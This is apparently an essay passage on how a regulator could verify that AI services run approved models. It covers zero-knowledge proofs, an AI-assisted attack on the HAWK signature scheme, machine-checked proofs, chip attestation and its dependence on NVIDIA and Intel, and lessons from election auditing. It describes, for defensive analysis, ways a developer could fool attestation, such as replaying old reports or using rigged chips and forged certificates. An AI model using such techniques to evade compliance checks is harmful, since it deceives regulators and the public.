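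The repair showed who could change the system. Within days, developers coordinated an emergency rule that rejected every Orchard transaction, followed by a corrected circuit with a new verifying key. A verifying key is the public data that a program uses to recognise valid proofs. An AI regime would need someone with similar power, because a regulator that could not replace a broken circuit would have to keep accepting forged proofs. But whoever held that power could also install a weaker circuit, and the change would look like maintenance to users. The rules should therefore state in advance who may order an emergency change, whom they must tell, and how soon they must explain it publicly.

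### HAWK and the assumptions behind the mathematics

Even a faultless circuit is secure only if some problem is hard to solve, and nobody has proved that the problems in common use are hard. Cryptographers publish their schemes, invite attacks, and gain confidence in the ones that survive.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A testing laboratory might one day use such a scheme to sign its certificates. NIST, the US standards agency, advanced HAWK to the third round of a competition in May 2026. A participant in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes the agency's view that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" still needed a more complete understanding.

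On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, whereas two rounds of expert review over two years had not found the weakness, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack effectively halves the length of HAWK's keys. For a small version called HAWK-256, the expected cost of recovering the secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, which makes the attack

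2^64 / 2^38 = 2^26 ≈ 67 million

times cheaper. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers could have doubled the key size, but that would have removed much of its appeal, and they withdrew it the next day.

The attack used a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, show that an attacker can recover a key by finding shortest vectors, the smallest steps between lattice points, in about n/2 dimensions. HAWK's designers had based their security estimates on an attack in 2n dimensions. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, remarks that the designers already knew most of the attack's ingredients.

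There had also been a false alarm in June 2026, when another group conjectured a far more damaging attack on HAWK that depended on several unproved assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing much of it with AI models and found that one assumption appeared to fail. A step that was supposed to succeed reasonably often succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a very small size, and in none of 51 trials at twice that size. A regulator relying on HAWK that summer would have had to reject one alarming paper and act on another within about a month, and could hardly have done so without independent cryptographers.

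Anthropic calls the discovery an example of cryptographic research working as intended, and the weakness did come to light before anyone depended on the scheme. HAWK was relatively new, so its failure is little evidence against hash functions that have withstood attack for decades. But two years of expert study gives less assurance than it used to, at least until someone has also used a strong AI model to look for weaknesses. An attacker who finds the next weakness may not publish it. If a laboratory's signature scheme failed, a forger could produce backdated certificates, so the regulator would need a separate record of which certificates existed before the failure.

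### What machine-checked proofs settle

In Lean, the proof-checking language that FlashProve's developers used, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. Specialists can study the kernel once and then rely on it for proofs of any length, whether a person or an AI system wrote them. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms.

Someone still has to read the theorem, though. Saarinen's slides show a 2026 result from OpenAI on how hard it is to find the lattice point closest to a given target, even approximately. The formal statement takes three lines. A reader can see that it concerns a number c between 0 and 1/2, but the conclusion uses two technical terms that are defined elsewhere. If either definition were wrong, Lean could still accept the proof, but the theorem would be about a different problem.

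Something like this happened on a small scale after the Orchard flaw. In June 2026, two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity spent a week on the corrected code and produced a Lean proof that Orchard's main circuit is sound and complete. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) expresses high confidence in the circuit but admits that the consultants "could accidentally have formalized different circuits". They had translated the circuit into Lean by hand, with AI assistance, and no automated process linked the translation to the code that Zcash runs. People had not reviewed every specification either.

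The auditors give an example of a fault that a proof can miss. One component, which hashes messages, lets a cheat choose part of the result when the message is empty. This fault blocked the proof, so the AI-written Lean version required every message to be non-empty. The resulting theorem was true but did not cover the faulty case. Orchard never hashes empty messages, so the omission was harmless there, but another system that reused the component might be vulnerable.

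Kolozyan and colleagues also found that most formal verification of zero-knowledge virtual machines covers the circuits' constraints but leaves other parts of the system unverified, and that people still have to trust the step that turns real code into a formal model.

An AI regulator should still want machine-checked proofs, because they free scarce specialists from checking long arguments line by line. The specialists can instead check that the circuit in Lean matches the one in use. Someone who understands the safety test must also compare the formal statement with the law. If the law requires "the tested model", a Lean proof cannot show whether the legislature meant only the weights or also the misuse filter.

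## Relying on chip makers for attestation

Attestation avoids the error-prone circuits and slow proofs of zero-knowledge systems. A developer can run its AI software unchanged on attested chips, which sign the evidence themselves. But the regulator has to rely on the chip maker at almost every step.

Suppose the developer in the running example serves its model on H100 chips from NVIDIA, the American company that dominates the market for AI hardware. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that these chips cannot protect a computation on their own. They need a server processor from Intel or AMD that has its own protection and attestation. If the developer uses Intel's, the regulator must check evidence from both NVIDIA and Intel.

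### From the factory to a passed check

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip, where only a security processor can read it. This key is a root of trust, meaning every later check depends on it and people have to accept it without proof. The factory could generate the keys so badly that outsiders can guess them, or someone could keep copies. Anyone with a copy can sign reports about software that never ran.

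Outsiders can't easily rule this out. In one support article, Intel responds to a customer who could not verify that a root key stays secret from the company. Intel says it removes all traces of the key from its systems after burning it into the processor. According to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*, older documents describe Intel keeping a copy of a different root key in a protected data centre, and Intel no longer publishes documentation about that key. When someone assembles a server with several processors, the processors agree on a further key. The server sends this key to Intel in a form that Intel can decrypt, and the key behind the server's certificate is derived from it. Intel could therefore probably compute the certificate's key too.

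The maker next certifies that a key belongs to a genuine chip. NVIDIA uses a chain of five certificates, in which each is used to verify the one below and NVIDIA signs the top one. A checking program keeps its own copy of the top certificate so that a server cannot supply a false one. Intel requires owners to register a server before it can attest, and again if they swap a processor. Its registration service determines whether each processor is genuine and "in good standing".

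A company that controls the top certificate could forge reports without a copy of any chip's key. It could create a new key on an ordinary computer, certify it as a genuine chip's key, and sign any report it liked. Its government could order it to do this, and a thief with the company's signing key could do it without the company's knowledge.

When the chip starts, unchangeable code in the silicon loads the firmware (the chip's built-in software) and checks that NVIDIA signed it. The chip also records hashes, called measurements, of its firmware and security settings. NVIDIA wrote the unchangeable code, and any mistake in it will last as long as the chip does.

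These measurements do not cover the AI model. Intel's TDX measures a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer that the rest of the server cannot look into. Software inside it would have to hash the model's weights and add the hash to the evidence. The developer would normally write that software, so the regulator has to review it. Sokolov (2026) notes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that not all deployments measure the model. He tested such a measurement on a simulated security chip, using a stand-in for the model's hash, and the check failed as it should when he changed the stand-in.

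The chip then signs a report containing the measurements. The checking program should send a fresh random number for the chip to include. If the regulator's programmers forget the number, the developer could replay a report from a day when it was running the approved model, however careful the chip maker has been. Sokolov's check caught a replay using such a number.

The program checks the report against a downloaded list of approved hashes for that version of the firmware. NVIDIA publishes and signs this list, so a match shows only that the chip is running firmware NVIDIA approved. If NVIDIA approved faulty firmware, or a court made it approve firmware with a hidden function, the chip would still pass. The regulator has more control over the software in the virtual machine. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, anyone may verify a report and choose which checks to perform, so a regulator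 can decide which model and serving program to accept.

Finally, the program checks whether the maker has revoked any of the certificates. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports this in real time. Intel publishes lists of the certificates it has revoked. A maker may learn too late that someone has stolen a key, or hesitate to revoke thousands of certificates at once. It could also revoke a sound certificate by mistake or under orders.

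NVIDIA runs the verification and certificate-status services and provides the reference values, and it advertises attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic. This confirmation can be independent of the developer, which matters a lot, but it still depends on NVIDIA.

### Public powers in private hands

Chip makers also decide how soon a machine with an unrepaired security flaw stops passing as up to date. On 10 February 2026, Intel disclosed flaws in TDX and published new requirements, according to its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. Intel's service will not supply those requirements by default until 10 February 2027. Until then, an unrepaired server can still pass as up to date unless the checking program requests the new requirements.

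Intel defends such grace periods by pointing out that an immediate change could deny service to a large share of users. That is a sensible compromise for most businesses, but a regulator guarding against help with biological weapons might not want to wait a year. It could request the strict setting, but that has also gone wrong. Scott_R_Intel told customers in a post on the company's forum, *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, that an "implementation oversight" in May 2025 made Intel's service demand a more extensive update than some machines needed. An honest developer could have missed the best result because of Intel's mistake.

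Intel can also end a machine's ability to pass attestation. Intel stops assessing a product for vulnerabilities after its servicing period, and from the next round of security updates the product no longer gets a positive result under the strict setting. This is prudent, because Intel should not vouch for processors it no longer examines, but it also obliges developers to buy new processors, which Intel sells.

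A chip maker could shut out a whole country without revoking anything. The data needed to check Intel's reports expire after 30 days, so if Intel stopped supplying fresh data, every check that respected the expiry date would fail within about a month, even though the servers had not changed. Customers can store NVIDIA's data on their own premises, which helps those with strict rules about where data may go, but NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* offers this only by agreement with the company.

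Chip makers also choose which attacks their products should withstand. In 2025 researchers showed that physical access to a machine can compromise current attestation, and Elod asked on Intel's forum how customers could recover, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*. A year earlier, after a researcher announced that he had extracted a root key, Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had physical access to machines that lacked the latest fixes and a recommended protection. NVIDIA's design is also not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, which the company treats as highly impractical, according to Gu and colleagues. Leaving out such attacks may be reasonable when a customer rents computers from a reputable cloud company. But an AI developer may own the building and have years alone with the servers, so a regulator would also need to control physical access, for example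 with seals and surprise visits.

If a law requires attestation to offer a model, NVIDIA's and Intel's decisions about grace periods and certificates determine who may operate, although voters did not choose either company to make those decisions. The companies also have commercial reasons to be lenient, because the developers they would expose are their customers.

Public authorities routinely rely on private manufacturers, as when police forces buy breathalysers and trading inspectors buy scales. An inspector can test a scale with a weight from another source, but no equivalent independent test exists for a secret key inside a chip. A chip maker does have a strong motive to stay honest, because proof of a single forged attestation could ruin its business worldwide. This motive is weaker if the forgery is unlikely to be discovered, or if the maker's own government ordered it.

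### China's questions to NVIDIA

In 2025 a government publicly questioned whether it could rely on a foreign chip maker. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator wanted NVIDIA to explain concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. The regulator's reasons, quoted by TRT World (2025), were that American lawmakers had called for tracking in exported chips and that American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

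NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". The following week it also denied that the chips contained kill switches, according to *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025).

The regulator relied on statements by Americans, which are weak evidence of a backdoor. NVIDIA would have denied a backdoor whether or not one existed. Attestation could not have settled the question, because a chip would still pass if NVIDIA's own approved firmware contained a hidden shutdown mechanism.

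Independent researchers are not much better placed to check the technology. Gu and colleagues could read the source code of only one component of NVIDIA's H100 protection system. They worked out the rest from experiments, patents and presentations, and in places could only speculate. NVIDIA's patents and a conference presentation even name different parts of the chip as the source of the attestation report. Gu and colleagues think this makes no difference to users, but it shows that the public documents leave much about the system unclear.

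*מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, 2026), published on the Israeli site ynet, reports that in November 2026 a US congressman said NVIDIA's representatives had privately admitted to him that the company can track its AI chips, contrary to its public position. It adds that Washington was promoting a law to require tracking and verification, to stop smuggling to China. On 30 November NVIDIA made its Fleet Intelligence system, which confirms a chip's identity and location, compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States. The system already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화"* (박, 2026).

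None of this shows that the H20 had a backdoor. Location software that customers know about is different from a hidden off switch, and NVIDIA's quoted denial in 2025 was about remote access and control. China's more general worry looks better founded now, because buyers of NVIDIA's chips have since found that pressure from Washington can change the conditions of use after the sale.

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how the US government also moved that month to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they may not buy. NVIDIA said it would apply the new rules worldwide. It also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). There may be good security reasons for these measures, but a French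 or Indian citizen whose regulator relied on NVIDIA's attestation would have no vote on them, while Americans can at least vote for the Congress that regulates the company.

A secret order to forge an attestation would be much more serious than a published export rule, and no such order is publicly known. A regulator outside the United States still has to plan for the possibility, particularly if its safety rules restrain an American developer that the US government wants to protect.

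### Reducing the dependence on a few companies

Using several vendors seems the natural remedy, but it helps only if a cheat would have to corrupt all of them. Suppose each of two companies has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of being compromised. The server in the running example depends on both NVIDIA and Intel, so the chance that at least one has failed is

1 − 0.99^2 ≈ 0.02.

The second vendor has nearly doubled the risk. The regulator could instead have a sample of replies rerun on attested chips from a rival maker, in a server with a different processor. If each whole system had the same one-in-a-hundred chance of failure, both would fail together with probability

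0.01^2 = 0.0001.

In practice the two chip makers would not be independent. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American, so one government could put pressure on all three. Different chips also round numbers differently, which can change a model's reply. The regulator would therefore have to tolerate small discrepancies, which might hide cheating. Hiring a second company as the checker is not enough either. Intel's attestation service can check NVIDIA chips, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

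Open chip designs would let outsiders look for backdoors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions two open-source designs for a root of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, which other researchers recommend for chips that would enforce AI rules. Outsiders still couldn't tell from an open design whether the factory built what the designers published, or what the closed parts of the same chip do. Nobody can add a new root of trust to the chips already in data centres. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware for counting a chip's computations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use. New roots of trust might well take as long.

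Public logs can help guard against secret changes to the software. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. It publishes the servers' software for researchers to inspect and lists every approved version in a log that it cannot secretly rewrite. A phone sends its data only to servers whose attested software appears in the log, so Apple cannot approve a special version for one target without leaving a public trace. An AI regulator could require the same kind of log for firmware and for the software that loads the model. But Apple also designs the chips and certifies their keys, and the log cannot reveal when a server falsely attests to a listed version while running different software.

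Catching that kind of fraud requires someone to examine the hardware and how the maker handles keys. Outside examination does find faults. A review of Intel's TDX software that Google published uncovered several vulnerabilities, for example. Inspecting finished chips is harder, because a thorough examination usually destroys the chip and the inspectors can only take samples. If one chip in a hundred is rigged, a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them with probability

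1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

If only one chip in a thousand is rigged, the probability that the sample includes one falls to about 0.26, and the inspectors still have to recognise the tampering. They would do better to sample chips from the developer's own data centre, since anyone helping that developer cheat would send the rigged chips there. Ansari argues that the realistic aim is to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible.

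The most ambitious remedy is to end the makers' sole control of the top certificate. A public body could hold the certificate's signing key, or each chip and firmware version could need that body's signature as well as the maker's to count as approved. Several countries could divide the key so that none could approve or revoke anything alone, and they could create it in a public ceremony. This would stop one company, or one government acting through it, from changing the rules in secret. The public body would still depend on the factory to tell it which keys are inside real chips, and it would need engineers skilled enough to recognize and refuse a bad update. If the key were divided, a single reluctant member could also delay the revocation of a stolen certificate in an emergency.

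NVIDIA and Intel have little commercial reason to give up their control over attestation, and small countries have little leverage over them. A regulator in such a country can at least accept other evidence of compliance. It could specify in advance what a developer may use if a chip maker withdraws its certificates, perhaps zero-knowledge proofs for a sample of replies or a supervised inspection of the servers. The chip maker could then make compliance slower and more expensive, but it could not decide alone whether a lawful service stays open.

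## Making errors detectable without trusting the software

Attestation can show which program a machine ran, but the program may be wrong. Election researchers faced this problem twenty years ago, when the United States was drafting new standards for voting machines. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) pointed out that confirming a machine runs certified software does not rule out errors in that software. Nobody can expect to find every error in a large program, so they wanted a way to check the election result without relying on the program.

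A voting system is software-independent if an undetected bug or alteration in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software can still be faulty, and the result can even be wrong, as long as a wrong result leaves evidence that someone can find. A system is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without holding the election again. Otherwise, they may learn that the result is wrong but have no way to recover the right one.

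Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests testing a design by imagining an intruder who can secretly replace all the software and asking whether she could change the winner without fear of detection. Finding her changes by reading the code does not count, because such searches are too difficult to rely on.

### One attack on three voting systems

On a paperless machine like the Nedap computers in Germany, the intruder could turn one in twenty votes for Adams into votes for Baker. The screen would show a vote for Adams while the memory stored one for Baker. Because the memory holds the only record, a recount would add up the same false votes. Her program could also read the machine's clock and count correctly until election day, so most testing would miss the fraud. Rivest and Wack rejected a proposal to have another vendor's machine keep a second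 electronic copy, because voters would still need software to see either record.

Now suppose voters mark paper ballots with a pen and feed them into a scanner. The intruder can make the scanner miscount, but she cannot change the pen marks. An AI service has no equivalent of these marks. If officials count enough of the ballots by hand, they will find the discrepancy, and a full hand count will identify the real winner. This design is strongly software-independent if the law lets the hand count replace the electronic one. If the law lets the hand count only reveal an error, Rivest and Wack class the system as weakly software-independent.

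End-to-end verifiable voting achieves software independence in a different way, because voters can check the encryption and the public list, and anyone can check the total. In many of these schemes, a voter who checks has at least a 1/2 chance of catching a misrepresented vote, so an intruder's chance of escaping detection shrinks with every check. Rivest and Wack suggest calling such schemes "virtually" software-independent, since detection is very likely but not certain. Software independence also does not rule out other kinds of dependence. Bernhard and colleagues note that a cryptographic voting system cannot produce convincing evidence if it relies on a mathematical problem being hard to solve and the problem is not, and that a paper system cannot do so if it loses track of its paper.

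One overlooked component can leave part of an otherwise sound system software-dependent. Rivest gives the example of a polling station that scans paper ballots but records who has voted only in an electronic poll book. Officials would have to trust the poll book's software to know how many ballots there should be.

The US Voluntary Voting System Guidelines of 2021 require software independence and accept both paper records and end-to-end verification as ways to achieve it. However, according to *U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems* (Haney, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), no technical specifications or evaluation procedures exist for end-to-end systems. For now, manufacturers can therefore get a system certified only if it uses paper records. Writing the missing specifications and procedures would take considerable work, partly because current end-to-end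 systems use non-standard cryptography that specialists would have to review. American authorities have used end-to-end verification in only four small elections.

### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Paper ballots offer little protection if nobody looks at them after scanning. Counting them all by hand is slow, especially in the United States, where one ballot may cover dozens of contests. In a risk-limiting audit, people inspect a random sample of ballots and keep checking more until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. Lawmakers or officials set it in advance, often at 5 per cent.

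The audit proceeds as follows:

1. Officials check seals, logs and poll books for signs that someone has lost, added or swapped ballots. Specialists call this a compliance audit.
2. Officials draw up a ballot manifest, which lists every container and the number of ballots in it. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) warns against using data from the voting system for this, presumably because a hacked system could leave ballots off the list.
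3. Once the ballots are in a fixed order, officials choose a random number in public. Colorado uses 20 rolls of ten-sided dice. A published formula turns the digits into a list of ballots to inspect, which nobody could have predicted but anyone can recompute.
4. People fetch those ballots and read them by eye. Scanning them again could repeat the original error, because different scanners often share software and settings.
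5. The auditors update a running score. If it reaches a set threshold, the result stands. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the election.

Random choice matters because a sample chosen another way can point to the wrong winner. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post-Election Tabulation Audits* (2024) describes an imaginary election with ten precincts of ten ballots each, which the Purple Party wins by 66 votes to 34. An auditor who takes the top ballot from each precinct finds four for Purple and six for its rival.

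Calculating the score takes only multiplication. Suppose the scanners report 55 per cent for Adams and 45 per cent for Baker. The score starts at 1. Each sampled ballot for Adams multiplies it by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and each ballot for Baker multiplies it by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the audit stops when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) works through the same rule for three candidates, with a separate score for the winner against each loser.

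To see why this limits the risk, suppose Adams did not really win. Then at most half the ballots are for him, and the average multiplier is at most

0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a game that is fair or stacked against him. He cannot expect to come out ahead, so his chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20.

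If Adams did win, the score tends to rise, but slowly. Thirty-two ballots in a row for Adams would be enough, since 1.1^32 ≈ 21, but a real sample will contain plenty for Baker. Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, give an approximation for the expected number of ballots, where α is the risk limit and m is the margin as a fraction:

2 × ln(1/α) / m² = 2 × ln(20) / 0.1² ≈ 600.

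A sample of 600 ballots is enough only a little more than half the time. Officials should start with two to four times as many to have about a 90 per cent chance of finishing in one round. The number hardly depends on the size of the electorate, so a country with ten million voters needs about as many ballots as a city with 100,000. Smaller margins require much larger samples, and the same formula gives about 60,000 ballots for a margin of one point.

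Officials can check far fewer ballots if the scanner records how it read each one, because they can then compare individual ballots with those records instead of treating the sample as an opinion poll. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020), in *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, estimate that this takes about 70 ballots for a 10-point margin and 700 for a one-point margin. Comparing whole batches requires checking many more. Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300.

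Comparison audits are faster than polling audits, but Verified Voting rates them as harder for the public to verify. This is because observers must also confirm that the scanner's records add up to the announced result, and officials must publish the records for the ballots they inspect.

### What observers can see and what they take on trust

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission sets three requirements for an "evidence-based election." Officials must collect trustworthy evidence of what each voter wanted, protect that evidence, and show that the outcome agrees with it. A risk-limiting audit meets only the third requirement.

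A layperson can follow most of the audit. She can watch the dice, check that officials open the right box, and look at each ballot as they read it out. She needs no training to notice that someone has recorded a mark for Baker as a vote for Adams, and she can recalculate the score on a phone. Most people will probably trust a statistician on the threshold of 20, but the argument for it is public and short, whereas nobody outside a chip factory can inspect how the factory handles its keys.

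Ottoboni and colleagues point out that anyone can check afterwards which ballots the formula selected, but only observers in the room can confirm that officials pulled those ballots and not others. Printing a known serial number on each ballot would help, but at some risk to the secrecy of the vote.

Custody is harder to watch because it lasts for days or weeks and involves many places. If someone swaps ballots in a warehouse before the audit, even a flawless audit will confirm the wrong winner. Bernhard and colleagues judged that, at the time of the 2016 presidential election, no US state had adequate rules for preserving its paper trail and proving that it had done so. Appel and colleagues recommend that at least two people, preferably from different parties, accompany the ballots whenever anyone handles them. Ottoboni and colleagues suggest starting the audit at polling places on election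 night, before the ballots go into storage. They admit that poll workers will be tired by then and that no observer can be everywhere.

Georgia's audits illustrate what such observation involves. For the 2020 presidential election, the state turned its audit into a hand count of every ballot. Party monitors and members of the public could attend, and some rooms became crowded, according to The Carter Center (2021), an American organisation that observes elections. In 2022 The Carter Center sent 40 observers to 33 of the state's 159 counties, where they also collected information on ballot security and custody. Citizens who don't attend still depend on such observers, though they may be able to rely on one from their own party.

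### Evidence that convinces other people

Rivest and Wack's definition requires errors to be detectable, but it doesn't specify who must be able to detect them or whether that person can prove they occurred. Appel and colleagues therefore add two requirements. A voting system is contestable if, whenever faulty software changes the outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is correct, officials can produce convincing public evidence that it is.

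Contestability protects a voter who has seen something go wrong. Suppose she chooses Adams on a touchscreen and the machine prints Baker. She knows what she pressed, but a poll worker cannot tell whether the machine changed her vote, she made a mistake, or she is lying. Filming herself would violate ballot secrecy and, in most places, be illegal. Defensibility protects honest officials from false accusations. If they cannot disprove them, a losing candidate can discredit a sound election with a few dozen false complaints.

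Hand-marked paper ballots can meet both requirements. Witnesses at a hand count will see whether the ballots match the reported result, which shows whether the scanner counted correctly, provided the ballots were well guarded. Appel and colleagues consider well-guarded, hand-marked paper ballots the only practical technology that qualifies.

End-to-end verifiable systems have more trouble, despite their mathematical proofs. STAR-Vote, a design that combines encryption with a printed record, lets a voter challenge the machine to show that it encrypted the printed vote correctly. If it did not, the challenge produces evidence that anyone can check. But if a voter chooses Adams and the machine prints and encrypts Baker, the machine will pass. The voter can discard that ballot and try again, but she cannot prove to anyone that the machine changed her choice. If she falsely claims that it did,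 officials cannot disprove her claim, because their proofs begin with the vote the machine recorded.

Prêt à Voter avoids this problem by having voters mark a paper form that lists the candidates in random order. The voter then detaches and discards the list of names, leaving a mark that only the election authorities can match to a candidate. Appel and colleagues think an audit of blank forms could make the system contestable, though the procedure is burdensome for voters. If the audit revealed tampering with the forms, however, a recount might not recover the true result. Scantegrity, which adds cryptographic checks to ordinary pen-marked ballots, satisfies both requirements, but only because officials can still audit the paper.

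Disputes at a later stage are easier to settle. Bernhard and colleagues call a system collection-accountable if a voter whose vote has gone missing can show an independent party evidence of the loss, such as a paper receipt she could not have forged. In Scantegrity, a special pen reveals a code beside the chosen candidate, and knowing a correct code is evidence of having cast that vote. So cryptographic schemes can give a voter strong evidence that her vote disappeared after she cast it, but it is hard to use them to prove how she meant to vote.

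### The dispute over machine-marked ballots

A voter using a ballot-marking machine makes her choices on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper ballot for a separate scanner to count. Rivest classified such machines as software-independent, assuming that enough voters would notice a wrong printout. He added that voters would not need tangible proof of an error, as long as they could detect and report it.

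Appel and colleagues reject that conclusion. They imagine hacked machines that alter 5 per cent of ballots, voters of whom 10 per cent read the printout carefully, and a 50 per cent chance that a careful reader notices the wrong name. The share of voters who ask for a new ballot is then

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0025,

or one in 400. The machines still get away with altering 4.75 per cent of ballots, which shifts the margin by 9.5 points, since each altered ballot takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to another. (Appel and colleagues give 9.75, apparently counting each corrected vote only once.) How often real voters check is a matter for experiments, but even a higher rate would leave officials in difficulty. If one complaint per 400 voters were enough to void an election, a small group of liars could void any election they expected to lose. If officials investigated instead, they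 might find malicious software, but they could not prove its absence. And a recount would only count the false printouts again.

Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, replied to an early version of this argument. He agrees that hacked machines could print false ballots but thinks officials can catch them by testing machines during the election. Auditors would arrive at random times, enter a test vote, inspect the printout and keep it out of the ballot box. If the machines alter 5 per cent of ballots at random, 60 tests catch at least one false printout with probability

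1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

The number of tests does not grow with the number of voters. Even one false printout produced in front of an auditor is evidence that others can examine. Wallach also wants officials to watch for an unusual number of voters asking to replace a ballot.

Random testing is weak because it assumes that the machines cheat at random. *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019) argues that voters can interact with a machine in so many ways that random testing cannot reliably find an attack large enough to change the outcome. Malicious software could alter only the ballots of people who vote slowly, enlarge the text or choose another language. Auditors would have to imitate all these voters in realistic proportions. To convince the public that they had done so, they would have to publish details of the tests, which would help an attacker avoid them.

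Counting replacement ballots also works poorly in small elections. Appel and colleagues suppose that the normal replacement rate is 1 per cent and that cheating raises it to 1.3 per cent. Officials would then need about 28,300 votes to keep the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a missed attack at 1 per cent each. If half the electorate votes, that rules out places with fewer than about 60,000 registered voters, which include 23 of California's 58 counties. Real replacement rates vary with the length and layout of the ballot, so the number of votes needed is probably higher.

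An audit of machine-marked ballots can still show that the scanners counted the printouts correctly. If auditors read the printed names rather than the barcodes, it can also expose machines that print the right names for the voter but a false barcode for the scanner. But if voters do not check those names, the audit cannot show that the printouts match what they chose. Wallach's tests would make a crude, widespread attack risky, and officials who use these machines should run them. If a test reveals that a machine altered votes, though, nobody can reconstruct the true votes, and the only remedy is to vote again.

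Wallach also argues that some voters cannot see a paper ballot or hold a pen, and that machines stop all voters from choosing too many candidates or leaving ambiguous marks. He cites the 2008 Senate race in Minnesota, where lawyers fought over individual ballots. Appel and colleagues answer that the state's canvassing board was unable to determine the voter's intent on only 248 of 2.9 million ballots. Ambiguous marks are therefore a weak reason to have every voter use a machine.

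The needs of disabled voters are a much better reason to have some machines. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) notes that US federal law requires private and independent voting, and that some advocacy groups see ballot-marking machines as the way to provide it. Appel and colleagues would keep the machines for people who cannot mark a ballot by hand. This would leave a hacker with fewer ballots to alter, usually too few to change the winner, but it would concentrate the remaining risk on disabled voters. Poll workers often neglect equipment that few people use, and a blind voter may need more software to read her printout to her.

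## Finding out whether people check, and how many need to

The case for ballot-marking machines depends on enough voters noticing a wrong printout. Psychologists can test whether people notice such errors by watching volunteers use voting systems, some of them rigged. The results also matter for AI, because a regulator that expects users to check an AI's replies is relying on people who probably care less about one reply than voters do about their vote.

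### The Rice University experiment

In *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems* (USENIX, 2014), Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues at Rice University tested three end-to-end verifiable systems: the paper systems Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II, and Helios, which runs in a web browser. Thirty-seven people voted on all three, in varying order. The researchers gave each participant a list of choices for 21 races and six propositions, and warned that they would ask everyone to verify their vote afterwards. The participants should have coped well, since their median age was 35, all but four had voted in a national election, and on average they rated their computer skills at 8 out of 10.

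They successfully cast only 58 per cent of their ballots, while many other voting methods that the same laboratory had tested reached 100 per cent. Many of those who failed believed they had voted, so they would have had no reason to ask for help.

Even fewer people managed to verify their votes, although the researchers counted almost any attempt to look up a vote as a success. Sixteen of the 37 participants (43 per cent) succeeded with Helios and 14 (38 per cent) with Scantegrity II. Of the 16 who succeeded with Helios, only eight had kept the code that identified their own ballot on the public list. Voters using Scantegrity II are meant to copy out a code for every choice. Nine people tried to copy all 27, and one got them all right.

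The participants had little trouble choosing candidates. Only five of the 111 ballots contained a wrong choice, fewer than the researchers had seen with older methods. But participants struggled with the extra steps. A Helios voter who has filled in and encrypted her ballot must still log in by email and submit it, or her vote is not cast. With Prêt à Voter, she must tear off the list of candidates, shred it and scan what remains. Acemyan and colleagues think people relied on their memories of ordinary elections, which don't have these steps. Participants often skimmed or ignored the long instructions, and after they had voted, Helios gave no instructions for verifying.

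The 42 per cent is probably too high as a forecast for real elections. The published designs for the two paper systems left many practical details open, so the researchers had to build their own versions, which may have caused some of the failures. In a polling station, someone would probably stop a voter who was leaving with an unscanned ballot. Neither reason applies to Helios, because the experiment used its real website and nobody can step in when a person votes at home.

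### What better design can fix

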